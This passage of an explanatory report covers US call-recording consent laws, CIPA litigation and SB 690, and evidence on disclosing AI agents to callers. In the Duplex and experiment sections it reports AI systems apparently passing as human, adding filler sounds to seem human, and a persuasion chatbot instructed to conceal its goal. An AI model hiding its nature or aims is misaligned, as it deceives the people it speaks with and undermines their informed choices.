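Lawsuits against hotel companies suggest that the practice was far from universal for years after *Kearney*. Omni played no announcement until its customers sued in 2013. Perkins Coie's *Are You Recording Your Customers' Calls* (2013) describes complaints from Californians who had called InterContinental's reservation center in Georgia. In *McCabe v. Intercontinental Hotels Group Resources, Inc. et al*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later approved a settlement over calls the group had allegedly recorded without notice. Winston & Strawn's *HoJo and Wyndham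 Agree to Pay $1.5 Million for Improper Phone* (2015) reports a settlement over recordings that allegedly began in July 2006, the month of the *Kearney* decision.

Lawsuits are a skewed sample because companies that announce they are recording don't get sued for it. To measure how many businesses announce their recording, researchers would need to call a random sample in both one-party and all-party states. They would also need to find out which of those businesses record, since the others have nothing to announce.

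### When is it cheaper to tell everyone?

A simple calculation helps explain why companies would play the same announcement to every caller. Suppose a company records all its calls. It can play the notice to everyone, or it can sort callers by state and play it only to those from all-party states. The figures below are invented, except for the $5,000, which is the amount in CIPA.

| Symbol | Meaning | Figure |
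|---|---|---|
| N_L | Calls a year from lenient (one-party) states | 880,000 |
| N_S | Calls a year from strict (all-party) states | 120,000 |
| c | Cost of one notice | 4.2 cents |
| e | Share of strict-state callers wrongly located in a lenient state | 5% |
| p | Chance that the company has to pay for a violation | 1% |
| D | Damages for each violation | $5,000 |
| F | Yearly cost of running two systems | $0 |

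Telling everyone costs c × (N_L + N_S). A company that sorts its callers plays the notice only to the strict-state callers it identifies correctly, which costs c × (1 − e) × N_S. It also expects to pay e × N_S × p × D for the callers it gets wrong, plus F for the second system. Both options include the cost of notices to correctly identified strict-state callers, so that part cancels out. What remains of the cost of telling everyone is the notices to lenient-state callers and a few to the strict-state callers whom the sorting company would have missed. Those few cost only $250 here, so the rule can ignore them. Telling everyone is then cheaper if:

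c × N_L < e × N_S × p × D + F

A five-second notice at $30 an hour of staff time costs about 4.2 cents, so the extra notices cost about $37,000 a year. Sorting would miss 6,000 callers from strict states. At a 1 percent chance of paying $5,000, each missed caller has an expected cost of $50, or $300,000 in total. The company should therefore tell everyone. Telling everyone would remain cheaper until a notice cost about 34 cents, or roughly 40 seconds of staff time.

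With the other figures unchanged, sorting becomes cheaper only if the company locates its callers very accurately (e below about 0.6 percent) or is very unlikely to pay for its mistakes (p below about 0.12 percent). Announcing to nobody would be by far the worst choice, with an expected liability of $6 million.

A notice probably costs less than 4.2 cents, since a machine can play it while the caller waits for an agent. It would cost more if it put some customers off, as learning that the agent is an AI conceivably might. The formula counts only the company's costs, not the callers' time, which would total almost 1,400 hours if a million callers each listened for five seconds.

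The $50 expected cost per violation is harder to check. A filing in *Sat Narayan v Fifth Third Bank* (2022) mentions a $28 million settlement with Wells Fargo for about 192,836 people, or roughly $145 each before legal fees. If that amount were typical, $50 would imply about a one-in-three chance of such a settlement. That may be too high for an average company, but even at $10 per violation, telling everyone would be cheaper in this example.

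### Where the calculation fails

The formula works only if the notice plays on every call before recording starts. In *Ades* the judge quoted an earlier decision that a violation occurs "the moment the surreptitious recording is made," so an agent who mentions the recording a minute into the call is too late.

Sometimes the notice doesn't play. In *Reyes v. Educ. Credit Mgmt. Corp* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California described a company that usually made its recorded warning mandatory for all incoming callers. One caller said he never heard it. The phone system had a setting that could leave the message unplayed, and the company required no other warning on incoming calls. In the example above, a company that notified everyone would still have an expected liability of $60,000 if the notice failed on 1 percent of strict-state calls. Sorting callers by location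 wouldn't solve this, because the notice could also fail for callers the company had located correctly.

An expected cost also doesn't show how unevenly the losses fall. A 1 percent chance of paying for each violation could mean 60 separate claims a year, or a 1 percent chance of a $30 million class action over all 6,000 violations. The expected cost is the same in both cases, but a cautious company would pay more than that to avoid the class action.

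Small firms may reasonably decide differently. For example, a plumber in Georgia who recorded 5,000 local calls a year and two from California would spend about $208 of staff time on notices. That would avoid at most $100 in expected liability, assuming he would otherwise warn neither Californian. His real risk is probably lower, since two callers are unlikely to support a class action. He might also need a new phone system to play the message, a cost that the formula leaves out.

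Other people need to record secretly. Giving notice could make the recording worthless to an undercover reporter, or to an employee collecting evidence against a manager. Under the formula, they would sort their calls by state or take the risk.

Individuals who record a call on impulse are unlikely to weigh the legal risk, and many may not know that another state's law could apply. *Kearney* offers them little guidance, because the court expressly declined to decide what happens when someone in another state makes an isolated recording of a personal call. The 1998 Florida decision is less reassuring, because it applied Florida's all-party law to a woman who recorded her own call from Georgia.

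## Who enforced the recording laws, and against whom?

Private plaintiffs have done the most to enforce recording laws against businesses, especially in California, where a person recorded illegally can claim $5,000 per violation. Prosecutors seem to have brought few criminal cases, and the best known were against individuals, several of whom had recorded the police. State attorneys general can also sue, and California's obtained $8.5 million from Wells Fargo in 2016. Since about 2023, plaintiffs have mostly used California's law against websites, and in September 2026 the state decided to end some of those suits.

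### Linda Tripp and Michael Hyde

Linda Tripp, a Pentagon employee who lived in Maryland, secretly taped her phone calls with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. The tapes exposed Lewinsky's affair with President Bill Clinton, which led to his impeachment. Maryland requires everyone's consent to record a call, and Tripp faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to Deseret News' *Tripp's wiretapping charges dropped*.

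Maryland's law punished only people who recorded "willfully," which the courts took to mean more than intentionally, so prosecutors had to show that Tripp knew she was breaking the law. Gilbert Genn, a state delegate sponsoring a bill to strengthen the law, called this standard "insane" in Capital News Service's *Tripp Case Prompts Effort to Strengthen Wiretapping Law* (1998). The standard made convictions harder, but it also protected people who recorded a call on impulse without knowing the rule.

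The Maryland State Prosecutor (2000), whose office took the case, found witnesses who could testify to what Tripp knew, including two Texas lawyers and her bridge club partners. Her immunity was a bigger problem, because federal investigators had promised not to use her testimony about Clinton against her and Maryland had to build its case without it. In May 2000 the judge found that Lewinsky had relied on her knowledge of Tripp's testimony to identify a key tape, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Criminal Prosecution in Md. Case Against Linda Tripp*. The judge would let Lewinsky testify only that she had not agreed to the taping. Without her to authenticate the tape, the prosecutor dropped the charges.

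He called the case a "Pyrrhic victory" but thought it had at least taught Marylanders how strict their law was. The Baltimore Banner was still citing the case two decades later, along with a 2019 charge against a college activist who had filmed a meeting in a congressman's office.

Massachusetts convicted Michael Hyde for recording the police. In October 1998, officers in the town of Abington stopped his Porsche for a loud exhaust and an unlit license plate. Hyde and the officers swore at each other, and the officers asked whether he had cocaine in the car. They let him go without a ticket. Six days later he went to the police station to complain and produced a tape of the whole encounter. An internal investigation cleared the officers, and the police sought charges against Hyde for making the tape.

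A jury convicted Michael Hyde on four counts after he secretly recorded the police officers who had stopped his car. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the convictions 4–2 in *Commonwealth vs. Michael J. Hyde* (2001). Hyde had argued that officers performing public duties had no privacy to protect. The majority replied that Massachusetts, unlike California, prohibits all secret recording, even of conversations that nobody expects to be private. Hyde could have recorded the officers legally if he had told them about the tape recorder or held it in plain sight. In principle, this is as simple as a bank announcing that it records calls, but it takes more courage for a motorist stopped by four officers at night.

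Chief Justice Marshall dissented, writing that Hyde was apparently the first person in Massachusetts convicted of recording an officer on duty in public. She added that, under the majority's reading, the man who videotaped Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991 could have faced charges if he had done it in Massachusetts.

Massachusetts passed its recording law in 1968 partly because the commission behind it had discovered that the local telephone company had been secretly recording customers' calls for decades, including their calls to each other. But the law exempts telephone companies that record in the ordinary course of business, but not citizens who record to collect evidence against the police.

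### How often do prosecutors bring charges?

The opinions in *Hyde* discuss similar cases from other all-party states. The table also includes the two Illinois cases in which the state's supreme court struck down its eavesdropping law in 2014.

| Case | Who recorded whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Beardsley*, Illinois, 1986 | An arrested man in the back of a squad car recorded the officers in front | Court reversed the conviction |
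| *Commonwealth v. Henlen*, Pennsylvania, 1989 | A prison guard suspected of theft recorded his own interrogation | Court found no violation |
| *State v. Flora*, Washington, 1992 | A man tried to record his own arrest | Court overturned the conviction |
| *Commonwealth v. Hyde*, Massachusetts, 2001 | A motorist recorded the officers who stopped him | Court upheld the convictions |
| *People v. Melongo* and *People v. Clark*, Illinois, 2014 | One defendant recorded a court official, the other a lawyer and a judge | Court struck down the law |

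In every case the defendant had recorded someone working for the police or the courts, and only Hyde's convictions survived. These cases aren't a fair sample of prosecutions, because the judges in *Hyde* were looking for cases like his and guilty pleas rarely produce published opinions.

There seems to be no national count of state prosecutions. For federal law, TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University, lists two prosecutions and two convictions in fiscal year 2026 in *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, though its figures may not cover the whole year. They include every kind of illegal interception under the statute, including wiretaps by outsiders. Federal law usually lets participants record, so even a complete federal count would reveal little about how often all-party states charge participants for recording.

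The numbers are small partly because secret recording is hard to detect. *Cell Phone Snooping* (Thompson, 1997) gave this as a reason why prosecutors had charged virtually nobody with eavesdropping on mobile phone calls. A participant's recording often comes to light only when that person uses it, as Hyde did when he took his tape to the police. Criminal enforcement therefore probably falls most heavily on people who record something to expose it, and much less on companies that file their recordings away.

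### The settlement with Wells Fargo

In 2016 California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, and five district attorneys sued Wells Fargo under the state's recording law. They alleged that the bank told customers about the recording too late in the call. Wells Fargo cooperated and settled about a month later for $8.5 million without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo Bank settles lawsuit over recorded phone calls*. The bank also agreed to disclose the recording at the beginning of customer calls.

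The customers received nothing. The six offices that had sued shared about $8 million, including about $7.6 million in civil penalties, and two organizations that promote consumer protection and privacy received $250,000 each. The people in the separate private case against Wells Fargo received a settlement worth about $145 each before legal fees.

A public official can act without waiting for an injured customer to hire a lawyer, and can overlook trivial violations. But an attorney general has many other laws to enforce. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which sponsored a bill to limit private suits under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), told legislators that the attorney general had never enforced CIPA against online activity. The Alliance offered this as evidence that the law was never meant for websites, but it could equally be evidence that the law needs private enforcement.

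### Why the $5,000 matters

Section 637.2 of CIPA lets victims sue for $5,000 or triple damages without proving any harm, and also ask for an injunction. Without the fixed sum, hardly anyone would sue over a secretly recorded customer service call. A customer who lost nothing could recover no damages, and one who lost $50 could claim only $150, which would cover little of a lawyer's fee.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defends the lack of a harm requirement. It argues that harms such as identity theft often come long after the privacy violation, so people who had to prove harm would often have no useful remedy.

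The fixed sum adds up in a class action. If each of the 192,836 people in the private Wells Fargo case had a claim for one violation, the bank could have owed about $964 million. It settled for about 3 percent of that. The settlement reflects bargaining under the threat of such a judgment more than any estimate of how much the recordings harmed the people on the calls.

*Smith v. LoanMe*, the California Supreme Court's 2021 decision on mobile and cordless phones, probably helped class actions in particular, because plaintiffs no longer had to show that each call was confidential. Confidentiality might differ from one caller to the next.

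### How the lawsuits moved to websites

Many business websites contain code from advertising companies that reports who is visiting and sometimes what they are reading. Plaintiffs have argued that this violates section 631, CIPA's wiretapping provision, because the advertising company is eavesdropping and the business is helping it. They must show that the advertising company tried to learn the contents of a communication while it was in transit, and judges have struggled to apply that wording to the internet. Federal judge Vince Chhabria called CIPA's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to start again.

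Section 632, which covers confidential communications, is harder to use because courts generally presume that people don't expect online messages to be confidential. A promise of privacy can defeat that presumption. Flo, an app that women use to track their reproductive health, had promised not to disclose what they entered, but plaintiffs alleged that it passed the information to Meta through Meta's software. A jury found that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded confidential communications without consent.

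From about 2023, plaintiffs found an easier claim to bring under section 638.51, which concerns pen registers. A traditional pen register records the numbers dialed from a telephone but not the conversation. California adopted the section in 2015 to guide police and courts on orders for such devices. But its text applies to "any person" who uses a pen register without a court order, and the definition of a pen register includes a "process" as well as a device.

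Plaintiffs applied those words to websites. They argued that a browser sends out a communication when it opens a web page, and that the visitor's IP address, a number that identifies a device's connection to the internet, is addressing information. Tracking software that records the address is a process, they argued, so it is a pen register. In *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), a federal judge accepted that software could fit the definition, and most federal trial judges in California who have considered the question agree.

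State trial judges have mostly dismissed these claims. One wrote that the plaintiff was only describing what happens whenever anyone visits any website. Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026) describes a tentative ruling from August 2026 in which a state appeals court took a middle position. The court thought that the law could apply to internet communications, but that an IP address alone was not enough because it identifies a communication's source, not its destination.

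Section 638.51 appealed to plaintiffs because they didn't need to show that anyone had obtained the contents of a message or violated an expectation of confidentiality. They also argued that a consent banner was no defense, since the tracking software ran as soon as the page loaded, before a visitor could click anything.

Plaintiffs had filed about 600 lawsuits against California businesses by early 2025, when the surge was starting, and 4,000 eighteen months later, according to Alliance for Legal Fairness figures that the Assembly committee quoted in July 2026. Tens of thousands of other businesses had received letters demanding money. As the bill's sponsor, the alliance had an interest in making the problem look large. Most of the recent suits concern website tracking, so the increase doesn't mean that companies have begun secretly recording more phone calls.

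The alliance also described a Los Angeles lawyer, working alone, who targeted about 40 plumbing, heating and air-conditioning companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in every case was another lawyer. Both had only visited the companies' websites and had never been customers.

A company may save money by settling even if it expects to win. Suppose a plumber receives a demand for $2,000, and a lawyer would charge $15,000 to defend the case. If the plumber can't recover legal fees, settling saves $13,000 even when a win is certain. If all 40 companies in the Sacramento example paid $2,000, the claimant would collect $80,000 without a judge deciding whether a website can be a pen register. These amounts are invented, but Senator Anna Caballero, who wrote the bill to limit the lawsuits, spoke of businesses that could afford to settle for "a couple thousand dollars."

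### What happened to SB 690

Caballero's SB 690 began in February 2025 as a bill about a memorial for police officers. A March amendment replaced that subject with changes to CIPA (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 690*, 2025). It exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's main prohibitions, in criminal as well as civil cases.

That exemption went far beyond websites. It borrowed its definition from a privacy statute that lists customer service and checking service quality among its business purposes. A company that secretly recorded customer calls to check its agents' work could perhaps have claimed the exemption. That would have undone much of *Kearney*, the 2006 decision that applied California's recording law to out-of-state companies. The Senate nevertheless passed this version in June 2025 by 35 votes to none.

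The bill then stalled in the Assembly. Labor leaders and advocates for victims of domestic violence worried about losing public enforcement tools, according to Jones Day. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) also reports an objection that the bill would let companies invade people's privacy whenever they could connect it to a business purpose. Privacy groups argued that California's consumer privacy law was no substitute. It lets consumers opt out of the sale of their data, but they may not know which outside companies are collecting it.

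Caballero agreed to a much narrower bill in July 2026. It dropped the proposed changes to sections 631, 632 and 632.7 and dealt only with lawsuits under section 638.51. The Assembly passed it 66 to 0 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended bill 39 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under SB 690 as Newsom signed it, only the attorney general can sue a private business for using a pen register on a website or app. The change also applies to claims still pending on 1 January 2027 in lawsuits filed during the previous two years. If the alliance's figures are right, roughly 3,400 of the 4,000 lawsuits were filed in that period. Not all of them include a pen register claim, and some will have ended before January.

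SB 690 changed who can enforce the rule but not the rule itself. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't declare website tracking lawful and that the attorney general could still bring the same claims. If the attorney general continues not to enforce section 638.51 against websites, it may become as weak in practice online as the federal tone requirement was. Someone can still sue a business for $5,000 for secretly recording their phone call.

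### Did private lawsuits make the law work?

There is a good argument that customers were mainly the ones who enforced call-recording laws against businesses. Omni, the hotel company, began announcing its recording only after customers sued. Prosecutors seem to have rarely pursued businesses. Public officials did make Wells Fargo improve its disclosure, but a company that recorded calls in 2013 had more reason to worry about millions of customers who might each claim $5,000 than about a few government offices.

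Critics argue that the law paid people who had suffered no harm, and paid their lawyers much more. The alliance cited an analysis of 64 health care class actions under CIPA, in which lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million per case and class members received an average of $17.67 each. These cases weren't about recorded customer service calls, where the payments may have been larger. A lawsuit that pays class members little can still be useful, since its main benefit may be that other companies start obeying the law, but only if the law requires something worthwhile.

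The two arguments are strongest for different parts of CIPA. A company that records calls can usually comply by saying one sentence at the start, which tells the customer something she couldn't otherwise know. Under the pen register theory, judges disagreed about whether the law applied to websites, and plaintiffs argued that asking for consent on the page came too late. The same $5,000 in damages therefore encouraged an easy and fairly clear improvement in call recording but led to many quick settlements in the website cases.

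Some suits over recorded calls also concern technicalities, such as a warning that failed to play, and some website lawsuits have exposed serious conduct, as in the Flo case. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection narrowed SB 690, it kept private suits under the wiretapping and confidentiality provisions because they often concern serious intrusions. It considered most pen register claims technical complaints about ordinary websites.

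Private suits have also changed websites. Goodwin says the threat of statutory damages led many businesses to adopt European-style consent banners, which annoyed users. It still recommends a banner that blocks all nonessential tracking until the visitor agrees.

### What happens in one-party states?

Customers in one-party states usually can't sue a business for recording its own calls with them, however large the available damages, because the business's consent is enough. The federal exception for recordings made to commit a crime or a tort rarely helps them, since recording for ordinary quality control has neither purpose.

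Website lawsuits are also harder under one-party laws because a business can consent to the tracking of communications with its own website. Plaintiffs may still argue that the tracking had a criminal or tortious purpose. There seems to be no reliable count of recording suits by state, so the difference in numbers is an inference from the laws and from the attention California receives.

Some of these cases arise in one-party states too. Goodwin names Florida, Pennsylvania, Washington and Arizona as other states whose wiretapping laws plaintiffs have used against websites. The first three are on both common lists of all-party states, but Arizona is on neither. Goodwin expects SB 690 to push plaintiffs toward these states' laws and the remaining sections of CIPA, so businesses outside California may face more of the lawsuits that California has just restricted.

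## What do people expect, and what does a notice change?

California's section 632 protects a phone call only if someone on it can reasonably expect that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Whether the law covers a call therefore depends partly on what callers expect, and an announcement works by changing that expectation. There is less evidence about what people expect of recording than about AI. The evidence on AI suggests that telling customers they are dealing with an AI can drive them away in some settings and make almost no difference in others.

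### The Flanagan tapes

The California Supreme Court settled what makes a conversation "confidential" under section 632 in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002). John Flanagan's wife, Honorine, installed a voice-activated tape recorder that captured his phone calls with his son Michael. She testified that John had agreed to the recorder, which would have been enough under one-party consent. Michael did not know about the recorder, so he had not consented.

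Michael used phone company records to show that she had recorded 27 calls. A jury found 24 of them confidential and awarded him $5,000 for each, or $120,000. The trial judge cut this to $5,000. The Court of Appeal raised it to $10,000 because it thought Michael had proved only two of the calls confidential.

California's appeal courts had been using two definitions of a confidential call. Under the narrower one, a call is confidential only if a speaker reasonably expects that nobody will pass on what was said. Michael would have had to prove the content of each call, but Honorine had recorded over the tapes she didn't consider useful. Some of the calls he described also contained little that was secret, such as reminders to tell the gatekeeper that he was coming. Under the broader definition, he needed to show only that he reasonably expected nobody to be listening in or recording.

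The Supreme Court unanimously chose the broader definition and sent the case back. It reasoned that anyone who shares a secret takes the risk that the listener will repeat it, but not the risk of an unannounced second listener, "whether that auditor be a person or a mechanical device." It also noted that the legislature had protected mobile and cordless calls regardless of content, and thought it would be odd to protect landline calls only when the speakers shared secrets.

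### Why the test is circular

Section 632 excludes any conversation in which the parties "may reasonably expect that the communication may be overheard or recorded." This makes the protection circular, because violations could become legal by being widespread. If every business recorded its calls without saying so and everybody knew it, a customer could no longer reasonably expect privacy, and section 632 would stop protecting her.

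The same circularity can also strengthen the law. If Californians are used to hearing an announcement, as the state's supreme court assumed in *Kearney*, a customer who hears none can reasonably conclude that the call isn't being recorded. That conclusion would be unreasonable if a brokerage's clients expect taping anyway, as the appeal judges in that case thought. Whether a call is confidential could therefore depend on what customers actually expect.

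The word "reasonably" limits the problem somewhat. A judge could hold that customers may reasonably expect businesses to obey the law, even if many businesses don't. But that expectation would come from the law, and the law is supposed to depend on the expectation. Section 632.7 avoids this problem for mobile and cordless phones because it applies regardless of what anyone expected, so the circularity matters less now than it would if most people still used landlines.

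### Do people know their state's recording rule?

Honorine Flanagan testified that she did not know her recording might be illegal. She had an obvious reason to say so, but her claim is easy to believe because the consent rule varies by state and sometimes by medium, and most people rarely need to know it.

It is hard to find a survey that asks Americans whether their state lets them secretly record their own calls, or whether they think doing so is wrong. It would be especially useful to ask the same questions in Georgia, a one-party state, and neighboring Florida, an all-party state. Floridians should be more surprised by a secret recording if the law shapes expectations, but the two groups should give similar answers if people learn mainly from the announcements that national companies play to everyone.

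The nearest evidence comes from healthcare. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72 percent of US adults think a healthcare provider should tell them if AI takes notes during an appointment, but only 56 percent want to be told if AI schedules the appointment. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,737 people these questions.

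Taking notes resembles recording more than scheduling does, so the gap might reflect discomfort about someone keeping a copy of a private conversation. But even more people, 81 percent, want to know if AI makes a diagnosis, which involves no recording. The survey had no question about an ordinary tape recorder, so we can't separate feelings about recording from feelings about AI.

Expectations may also depend on the medium. *Speaking in Private* (2025) describes three studies in which consumers expected different levels of privacy depending on whether they spoke or typed to a device. Results about typed chats therefore may not apply to phone calls.

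### Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of an AI system called Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. The people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci objected that Duplex did not identify itself and added "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive them, according to Fortune (2018). She called it "horrifying." Within days Google promised to build disclosure into the system.

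The next version Google tested told people that the call was automated and would be recorded, in a sentence that takes about two seconds to say. Scientific American gives the opening as roughly "I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client," followed by "This automated call will be recorded."

By November 2018 at least one call opened differently. Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls* quotes a caller who told a restaurant, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded." The caller never mentioned being automated. According to The Verge (2018), Google explained that it discloses the automation on fully automated calls but that employees handle some of the others. The caller may therefore have been human, with no automation to disclose. But The Verge's reporter could hardly tell the call apart from Google's earlier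 recordings of Duplex.

To work out that the caller was human, the restaurant needed to know that Google always discloses when a call is automated, and in 2018 hardly any restaurant can have known that. Similarly, hearing no recording notice reassures a customer only if she knows that businesses normally give one. A disclosure rule that everyone follows can therefore inform people even on calls with no disclosure, provided most people know the rule.

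### Do people take the notice in?

People who answered Duplex calls did not always take in what it said at the start. In May 2019 The Verge spoke to Myriah, a pub worker who couldn't recall whether Duplex had said that it was a robot or that it might record the call. The pub was often too loud for her to hear every word. A waitress at a Thai restaurant in Queens, busy with the lunch rush, hadn't noticed that the caller ID said Google Assistant.

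Speed may matter as well as noise. *Google Duplex Call* (2018), a trade-press article, argued that Duplex moved so quickly from the recording notice to its request that people would probably just answer the request. Companies that play a recorded warning before the agent joins avoid this problem, but callers have to wait a few seconds.

These examples show that people can miss a notice, but not that they stop paying attention to it after many repetitions. To test habituation, researchers could play the same announcement to the same callers over several months, then change the wording or leave it out and see who notices. A customer of a large bank has probably heard the recording announcement hundreds of times, while most participants in AI disclosure experiments see a label once.

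Asking people afterwards whether they saw a notice isn't reliable either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI about a political issue. Nearly 98 percent of the people who saw only an AI label correctly recalled it, but 29.5 percent of those who saw no label also remembered one. People may remember a notice because they expect one, which complicates lawsuits where a customer and a company disagree about whether the recording warning played.

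It is also unclear whether callers treat the announcement as a choice. Omni argued that a hotel's warning doesn't change what callers do. If so, callers may not mind being recorded, or they may mind but want a room more. To find out which, someone would have to offer callers an unrecorded line and count how many took it.

Duplex did offer a way to avoid being recorded. When a reporter testing the system in June 2018 asked what would happen if he or she objected to the recording, it said it would call back on an unrecorded line. A human operator phoned within minutes and completed the booking. This was more than California's recording law requires, but the restaurant got it only because the person answering asked.

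### Surveys on AI disclosure

Large majorities say they want to know when a company uses AI. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), 79 percent agreed that companies should have to disclose it. Ipsos (2026) found that 75 percent of Germans thought the same about products and services that use AI. A survey by the software vendor Invoca, *AI in Customer Experience* (2026), is closer to the case of a voice agent. In it, 83 percent of US consumers said it matters that a brand's AI identifies itself, including 57 percent who said it matters a great deal.

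These questions present disclosure as having no downside, so it is unsurprising that few people said no. Asking what people would do with the information is more revealing. ServiceForge's *Keep Service Human* (2025) asked 6,000 people what they would do if they phoned a business and reached an AI. About 29 percent said they would hang up, 33 percent would continue, and 33 percent weren't sure or said it would depend. ServiceForge is also a vendor, and it counts every hang-up as a lost job for the business.

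Many people seem to want access to a human more than they want a label. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 3,566 customers and found that 87 percent thought companies that use generative AI in customer service must offer a human agent. Half also said this kind of AI made their interactions easier. In the Pew survey, Yam and colleagues found that 63 percent wanted more say over whether their healthcare provider uses AI, while 21 percent were comfortable with the say they had. Disclosure alone would not satisfy people who want a human agent or more say over the use of AI.

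### What disclosure did to sales

The best-known experiment on chatbot disclosure found that it greatly reduced sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* reports that the customers came from a financial services company and that the researchers varied whether and when the chatbot identified itself.

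Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed their identity before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 0.8 times the level of inexperienced workers.

Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, had much shorter calls, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though its competence hadn't changed. Disclosing later in the call reduced the negative effect, as did a customer's previous experience with AI. But late disclosure would be a poor basis for a law, because it leaves customers uninformed while they are making up their minds.

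These calls were highly structured, used 2019 technology, and went to customers who hadn't asked for them. Someone phoning about a wrong charge has a reason to stay on the line, and many more people have now used AI. Both differences should make the penalty smaller, but no published sales experiment seems to have repeated the comparison with current models.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports a smaller effect at a truck-sharing platform that used a voice chatbot to call 11,000 drivers. Disclosing the chatbot's identity at the start reduced the probability of a response by around 11 percent. The article's reference number dates from 2022, so the chatbot probably predates current models too.

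The researchers also gave the chatbot interjections and filler words, much like the sounds Tufekci had objected to in Duplex. These raised the response probability by more than 5.6 percent and the length of conversations by 24.9 percent. The platform still benefited when the chatbot used these sounds and also disclosed its identity. A company can apparently tell people they are talking to a machine and then make it sound human, and disclosure rules that require only the announcement would allow this.

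The difference between 80 and 11 percent can determine whom a company tells. In the earlier recording example, telling everyone was cheaper than sorting callers by state as long as a notice cost less than about 34 cents. Suppose hiding an AI carried the same expected liability and each call earned the company $2 when it said nothing. These figures are invented. If disclosure cut those earnings by 80 percent, each notice would cost more than $1.60, and the company would tell only the callers it had to. If disclosure cut them by 11 percent, each notice would cost about 26 cents, including staff time, and the company would tell everyone.

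Two newer field experiments come close to the question but don't answer it. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that job applicants interviewed by AI voice agents were 12 percent more likely to receive offers. People can have productive conversations with current voice agents, but job applicants have an unusually strong reason not to hang up, and the experiment did not test disclosure.

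Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a trial, *Justification for AI Use*, of a phone agent that books appointments for a large technology company. They planned to include 8,000 customers, half of whom would hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI was calling, for example that it could offer earlier appointments. They have posted no results. The trial would measure whether an explanation helps, but not any negative effect of disclosure itself.

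### When people already know

A notice can't change what people believe if they already know they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, including the group that had seen no label. The researchers ran the experiment with a 2026 model in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply.

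Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. Participants talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and they rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The chatbot's server never received the group assignments, so the chatbot couldn't adjust its arguments to a participant's group.

| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
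|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference to how persuasive the chatbot was, how warmly people felt about it or how manipulative they found it. Telling people the chatbot's aim roughly halved its influence. That disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, so it isn't clear which part made people wary. Participants who saw it also argued back more and judged the campaign's methods less acceptable.

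This doesn't show that the sales penalty has disappeared. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could continue with the survey, so the experiment couldn't detect people who would have left as soon as they learned they were talking to an AI. Participants also typed their messages. A convincing AI voice on the phone is probably harder to identify, so more people would learn something from a label.

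If nearly everyone recognizes a typed chatbot, rules that depend on likely confusion may not require a label for it. California's AB 1609 is one such rule, and it could apply to fewer cases as people grow used to AI agents, much as section 632 would if people came to expect secret recording. The consequences differ because a customer who correctly assumes she is talking to an AI already has the information a disclosure would give her, while correctly assuming that a company is secretly recording her does not stop the recording.

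The recording announcement may have the same weakness as the AI label. Callers who already assume that a company records them learn little from the announcement. They might learn more from hearing how long the company keeps the recording or who can listen to it.

### Trust

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the person or organization that used it. Schilke and Reimann found this effect in 13 experiments cited in *LLM or Human?*, a 2026 paper on research summaries. They found that trust fell because others saw the AI users' conduct as less legitimate, and that it fell less among people with positive views of AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) adds that the experiments had more than 3,000 participants and that trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use.

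That is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which the AI label alone didn't make people judge the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. One possible reason is that nearly all of their participants knew they were talking to an AI even without the label, whereas a label can still confirm the suspicions of people who aren't sure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also asked whether the campaign's methods were acceptable and whether it deserved penalties, which isn't quite the same as measuring trust. If the first explanation is right, a company would lose little trust by labeling a voice agent that callers already recognize as AI, but more by labeling one that they could mistake for a person.

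Trust may also depend on how common AI is in a given setting. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes research in which people trusted AI-written content less when they believed the content around it was a mix of AI and human writing. Customer service currently has a similar mix of AI and human agents. If that result carries over to phone calls, the loss of trust could shrink once callers expect an AI every time.

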